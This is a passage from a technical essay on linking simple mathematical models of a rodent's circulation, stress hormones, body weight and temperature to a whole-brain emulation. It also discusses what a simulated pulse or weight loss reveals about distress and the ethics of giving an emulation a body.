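Firing is half its maximum when pressure equals the midpoint and levels off at high pressures. Most of the equations take effect instantly, but the baroreceptors adjust to a new pressure with a time constant of 1,000 seconds, and renin acts with a time constant of about ten hours.

Morris's model also uses equations to calculate the autonomic nerves' firing from the baroreceptors' firing. In a living rat, the brainstem controls this response. A modeller who attached the model to an emulation with a brainstem would have to replace those equations with the emulated neurons. Otherwise fear or pain in the emulation could never change its pulse.

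After the team fitted the daily rhythm and some baseline values, the rat model reproduced the daily rhythms of heart rate and blood pressure recorded in living rats. When the team simulated drugs acting on 50 molecular targets, none of the predicted changes went in the wrong direction. But the model predicted that stimulating the parasympathetic nerves would raise the resistance of a rat's blood vessels, whereas experiments had found that it fell. The model leaves out pain, stress and anaesthesia, so nobody has tested it in the conditions that matter most here. A mouse model would also need its own parameters.

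Morris and colleagues calculate average heart rate rather than individual beats, so producing heart rate variability would require a more detailed model. *Baroreflex contribution to blood pressure and heart rate oscillations* explains that early models of the circulation did not reproduce its spontaneous rhythms, and that later ones produced a ten-second rhythm by giving the feedback a delay and a nonlinear response.

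The baroreceptor model by Mahdi and colleagues is more detailed too. It calculates how much pressure stretches the artery wall, how far the stretch deforms the nerve endings, and how fast the nerve fires as a result. In tests against rat recordings, versions of the model could reproduce the burst of firing after a sudden rise in pressure and the pause after a sudden fall. The model would need a pressure that pulses with each heartbeat to produce realistic firing within the beat, and Morris's averages can't provide that. A modeller could instead use a simulated heart with one or four chambers, as in *Sensitivity analysis of closed-loop one-chamber and four-chamber models with baroreflex*.

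### Pituitary and adrenal glands

Models of the stress axis can be even smaller. Lombard, Upton and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, use two equations. Here A is ACTH, C is cortisol, and D is the drive from CRH:

rate of change of A = D × Kᵐ ÷ (Kᵐ + C(t − τ)ᵐ) − g × A

rate of change of C = r × Aⁿ ÷ (Hⁿ + Aⁿ) − h × C

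The last term in each equation is the rate at which the body clears the hormone. C(t − τ) is the cortisol level a short time earlier. When that level equals K, the pituitary releases half as much ACTH as it would without cortisol. The adrenal glands release cortisol at half their maximum rate r when ACTH equals H. The exponents m and n set how sharply each gland responds.

The delay τ can turn a steady drive into pulses. Cortisol keeps rising after it reaches the level that should stop it, so ACTH falls too far. Cortisol then drops too low before ACTH recovers, and the cycle repeats.

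The 2010 model by Walker and colleagues has a similar structure. In it, a constant drive produces roughly hourly hormone pulses in rats, but only at intermediate strength. A weaker or stronger drive gives a steady hormone level. The 2012 experiment tested this prediction by infusing CRH into rats at a constant rate during the six hours when they normally produce little of it. At 0.5 micrograms an hour, corticosterone pulsed about 0.9 times an hour in all six rats. At 1.0 and 2.5 micrograms an hour, it rose and stayed high.

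The total response to 2.5 micrograms was not significantly larger than to 1.0. Corticosterone may therefore stop rising once the command is strong enough. If so, severe distress and even worse distress would look the same in a simulated blood sample, although the CRH neurons might still show a difference.

A model that matches the hourly hormone pulses may still have the wrong mechanism. *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* (Churilov and Milton, 2022) describes a model in which the pituitary releases ACTH in pulses, and this model oscillates even when the adrenal delay is zero.

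Lombard's team fitted its equations to 24-hour hormone recordings from ten healthy people, nine of them men, whose hormone pulses were about half as frequent as those of rodents. The team had no measurements of CRH, so it represented stress as an artificial bump in the drive, and it warns that different combinations of parameters may fit the recordings equally well. An emulation could supply the activity of every CRH neuron, but none of these models specifies how many spikes make one unit of drive. Kim's recordings of CRH neurons and corticosterone during loud noise would be a useful starting point for that conversion.

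In Lombard's equations, cortisol acts on the pituitary but not on the brain. Adding these equations to an emulation would give the observer a hormone level, but the emulated brain would still lack the hormone's input. To restore that input, the modeller would also have to give the emulated neurons corticosterone receptors and specify what the hormone does to each type of cell.

### Energy stores and body heat

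Guo and Hall (2011), in *Predicting Changes of Body Weight, Body Fat, Energy Expenditure*, model a mouse's weight from what it eats. With energy in kilocalories and mass in grams, their energy balance is:

9.4 × change in fat + 1.8 × change in lean mass = energy eaten − energy spent

For a mouse on ordinary food at 22°C, and leaving out the small cost of building tissue, the energy spent per day is:

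2.1 + 0.15 × lean mass + 0.03 × fat + 0.22 × body weight + 0.4 × change in daily intake

At its normal intake, a 25-gram mouse with 3 grams of fat burns 2.1 + 3.3 + 0.1 + 5.5, or about 11 kilocalories a day. If pain halves its intake to 5.5 kilocalories, the equation's last term becomes 0.4 × −5.5, which lowers the energy it burns by 2.2, to 8.8. The daily shortfall is then 3.3 kilocalories, the energy in about 0.35 grams of fat. That is only 1.4 percent of the mouse's weight, so a 5 percent loss would take about three and a half days if the mouse lost only fat.

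Lean tissue holds much less energy per gram than fat, so the mouse would lose weight faster if it also lost muscle. Living mice can also lose weight overnight because they have emptier guts or drink less, and the model doesn't track either. So it might miss part of the early weight loss that makes weight such a good marker on the day after surgery.

The team set the model's parameters using 47 male mice, then used the same parameters to predict the weight and fat of 30 others as they switched between ordinary and high-fat food. Most predictions were within one standard error of the measurements. None of these mice was injured or ill. *Evaluation of a Mathematical Model of Rat Body Weight Regulation* (Selimkhanov, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) adapted the model to rats. The adapted model described their weight well during a 23-day drug study but failed on part of the data.

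Guo and Hall feed measured food intake into their model. An emulation would have to generate its own intake, which requires virtual food and a body that can eat it. The modeller would also have to add leptin, and couldn't make it proportional to fat. *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty* explains that leptin falls within hours when an animal fasts, long before most of its fat has gone.

For temperature, the equation in Behrouzvaziri, Fu and colleagues (2015), *Orexinergic Neurotransmission in Temperature Responses to Methamphetamine and Stress*, links a sympathetic command directly to a rat's core temperature:

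89 minutes × rate of change of temperature = command − (temperature − 37°C)

The command is in degrees. A constant command of 2 eventually raises temperature by 2°C, but by only about 0.6°C in the first half hour. The team fitted the model to rats given methamphetamine and represented the stress of each injection as a brief input to cells that are probably in the hypothalamus. They inferred the commands from the rats' temperatures instead of recording neurons, so the conversion from spikes to degrees is unknown here too.

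A mouse also warms up when it moves. Burks and Smarr (2026), in *Dynamical model of aperiodic locomotor activity effects on mouse core body temperature*, calculate temperature one minute at a time:

change in temperature = a × activity − b × (temperature − minimum temperature)

The researchers calculated the temperature of each of 26 mice for every minute of 14 days, using only its movements and one starting temperature. The results followed the measurements much more closely than an older model's did. But the researchers had fitted a, b and the minimum to the same 14 days, so this was not a prediction of new data. Daily and shorter rhythms remained unexplained. The equation also has no term for stress, so it would not predict any warming in a frightened mouse that stood still.

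The temperature and weight models have to share information, because most of the energy a mouse spends becomes heat. *Body Temperature Measurements for Metabolic Phenotyping in Mice* gives the heat balance, leaving out evaporation:

heat production = conductance × (body temperature − air temperature)

Conductance measures how easily heat escapes. Suppose the 25-gram mouse is at 37°C in a 22°C room, a difference of 15°C. If eating less cuts its heat production from 11 to 8.8 kilocalories a day, the difference falls to 12°C and its temperature to 34°C, unless it reduces its heat loss by curling up or narrowing the blood vessels in its skin. An emulation that ran the two models separately could lose weight from eating too little yet stay warmer than its heat production would allow.

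### Connections to the brain and computing cost

Organ models with a handful of variables can work with a detailed brain. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the best places to join models are bottlenecks, where many signals pass through a few cells, such as the motor neurons that carry all movement commands. The models on each side can have different levels of detail. The table lists the main connections for each organ model.

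| Model | Brain cells that send commands | Main brain cells that receive the result |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation (Morris and colleagues) | C1 and other sympathetic neurons, and vagal motor neurons, in the brainstem | Nucleus tractus solitarius |
| Stress axis (Lombard and colleagues) | CRH neurons in the hypothalamus | Cells with corticosterone receptors, including many in the hippocampus |
| Energy stores (Guo and Hall) | Circuits for eating and movement | AgRP neurons and other cells with leptin receptors |
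| Temperature (Behrouzvaziri and colleagues) | Raphe pallidus | Preoptic neurons in the hypothalamus |

Most of these connections need an extra step. C1 neurons don't reach the heart, for example, so a modeller would have to add the sympathetic neurons in the spinal cord or estimate what they do.

The brain and organs also have to exchange signals often enough. Eon's fly exchanges them every 15 milliseconds, which would be more than enough for hormones and average heart rate. But in Radaelli's intact rats, the intervals between beats had a standard deviation of only about 5 milliseconds. To reproduce heart rate variability, the heart model would have to time its beats more finely than that.

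Simulating the organs would take very little computation compared with simulating the brain. Together, the models in the table have fewer than 50 variables, whereas a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. If the computer updated everything once a millisecond, it would make more than a million neuron updates for every organ update, even before counting connections between neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main limits on large brain simulations are now memory and the speed of moving data between processors. The organs would hardly affect either. The joints and muscles that an emulation needs for eating would take more computation than the organs.

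The larger difficulty is how much time must be simulated, since the underfed mouse needed three and a half days to lose 5 percent of its weight. If an emulation ran at a tenth of normal speed, the same loss would take five weeks. Speeding up only the metabolism wouldn't solve this, because hunger would build up too quickly for the brain's cycles of eating and sleep.

### How much evidence a simulated pulse adds

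A simulated heart would let an observer take an emulation's pulse, but the pulse would reveal little that the observer couldn't already learn from the brain, because the heart model calculates it from the brain's commands. An observer who already knew those commands and the state of the heart would learn nothing more from the pulse about whether the emulation was in distress.

Suppose an emulation has a 10 percent chance of being in distress, and a strong sympathetic command is three times as likely when it is in distress as when it is not. The command raises the odds of distress from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 percent. The fast pulse that follows does not change the odds. An observer who counted the pulse as separate, equally strong evidence would multiply by three again and wrongly arrive at 9:9, or 50 percent.

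A living mouse's pulse also depends largely on commands from its brain, but it is more useful than a simulated pulse because a vet can't read those commands.

A simulated organ may still be a convenient summary. Heart rate combines the activity of a great many neurons, and weight combines days of eating, movement and heat production, so an observer who had recorded only a few cells, or only the last hour, could learn something from either. If the modeller also simulated a wound or an infection, the organs could change without any command from the brain. Such a change would be evidence of the wound or infection, but not of how the emulation felt about it.

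### Comparison with living mice

Simulated organs would be more useful for checking the emulation against living mice. Nobody can record every C1 neuron in a mouse after surgery, but Arras's team recorded heart rate in mice for days after surgery. Experimenters could give an emulation the nerve signals that a similar cut would produce, with and without a simulated painkiller, and compare its heart rate and appetite with those of the living mice. With a simulated metabolism, they could also apply the weight cut-offs from Leitner's data, which can't be used on an emulation that has no body weight.

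The comparison is informative only if the modeller sets the organs' parameters beforehand, using data from other living animals. With 43 adjustable parameters in the circulation alone, a modeller could probably make a badly wrong brain emulation produce a convincing pulse. Guo and Hall's validation is a good example, because they fixed their parameters before making any predictions.

Cutting a simulated nerve would be a harder test. If an emulation of a rat lost its baroreceptor signals, its heart should speed up by about 60 beats per minute within a day, and the variance of its blood pressure should rise about fivefold, as in Radaelli and colleagues' rats. The emulation would have to reproduce these changes without learning them from recordings of such rats. Experimenters could then reconnect the nerve and see whether the changes disappeared.

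Passing these tests would show that the emulated brain controls its organs realistically, but not that it feels anything. If it does feel, an observer would have better reason to interpret its commands to those organs as they would a mouse's.

### The ethics of adding a body

Adding a body might make distress easier to detect, but it might also make distress possible, or make it worse. On Solms's account, an emulation can't feel hungry unless it has a food supply to regulate. If James was right, giving the brain a pounding heart might also give it fear. Sandberg suggested leaving pain systems out of virtual animals, and the same reasoning would favour leaving out the organs.

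But leaving these systems out isn't clearly safer. The emulated brain might be in a lasting state resembling starvation or a collapse in blood pressure, which a simulated body could relieve. Zanichelli and colleagues don't discuss this choice because they set ethical questions aside.

Whether to add a simulated body depends on two quantities that nobody can yet measure, which are how likely the emulation is to feel anything and how bad its experience would be if it did. Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation without a body has a 10 percent chance of feeling, with distress of 6 on some scale, and that a body would raise the chance to 20 percent but lower the distress to 2. Adding the body then reduces the expected distress from 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the chance of feeling without a body is only 2 percent, adding one instead raises the expected distress from 0.12 to 0.4. Someone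 who thinks that feeling depends heavily on the body therefore has more reason not to add one.

Detecting pain better is a fairly weak reason to add a simulated body, because an observer can already read the commands the emulated brain sends out. Stronger reasons are that a body might relieve any distress caused by missing bodily signals, and that it would give researchers a chance to learn from living animals what the commands mean.

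A modeller could get some of the benefits by calculating the organs' responses for researchers to observe while sending the brain only constant, resting signals. Researchers could then compare the emulation's pulse with a mouse's, but the emulation would never receive signals of a racing heart or an empty stomach. One drawback, as the stress-axis example shows, is that the brain's commands during pain could be stronger than a real animal's. If predictive theories of emotion are right, the lasting mismatch between the brain's commands and the unchanging signals it receives could itself be unpleasant.

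With a closed loop, the modeller could limit what happens to the body, for example by always providing food or capping how far blood pressure can fall. Each limit would also remove a marker, since weight loss can't indicate distress if the body is prevented from losing weight. Using weight as a marker means letting the emulation eat too little for days, so researchers should stop a run at the first sign of trouble in its commands or appetite. They could then restart the emulation from a state saved before the experiment, which would erase its memory of the bad days but wouldn't undo any suffering it had experienced.
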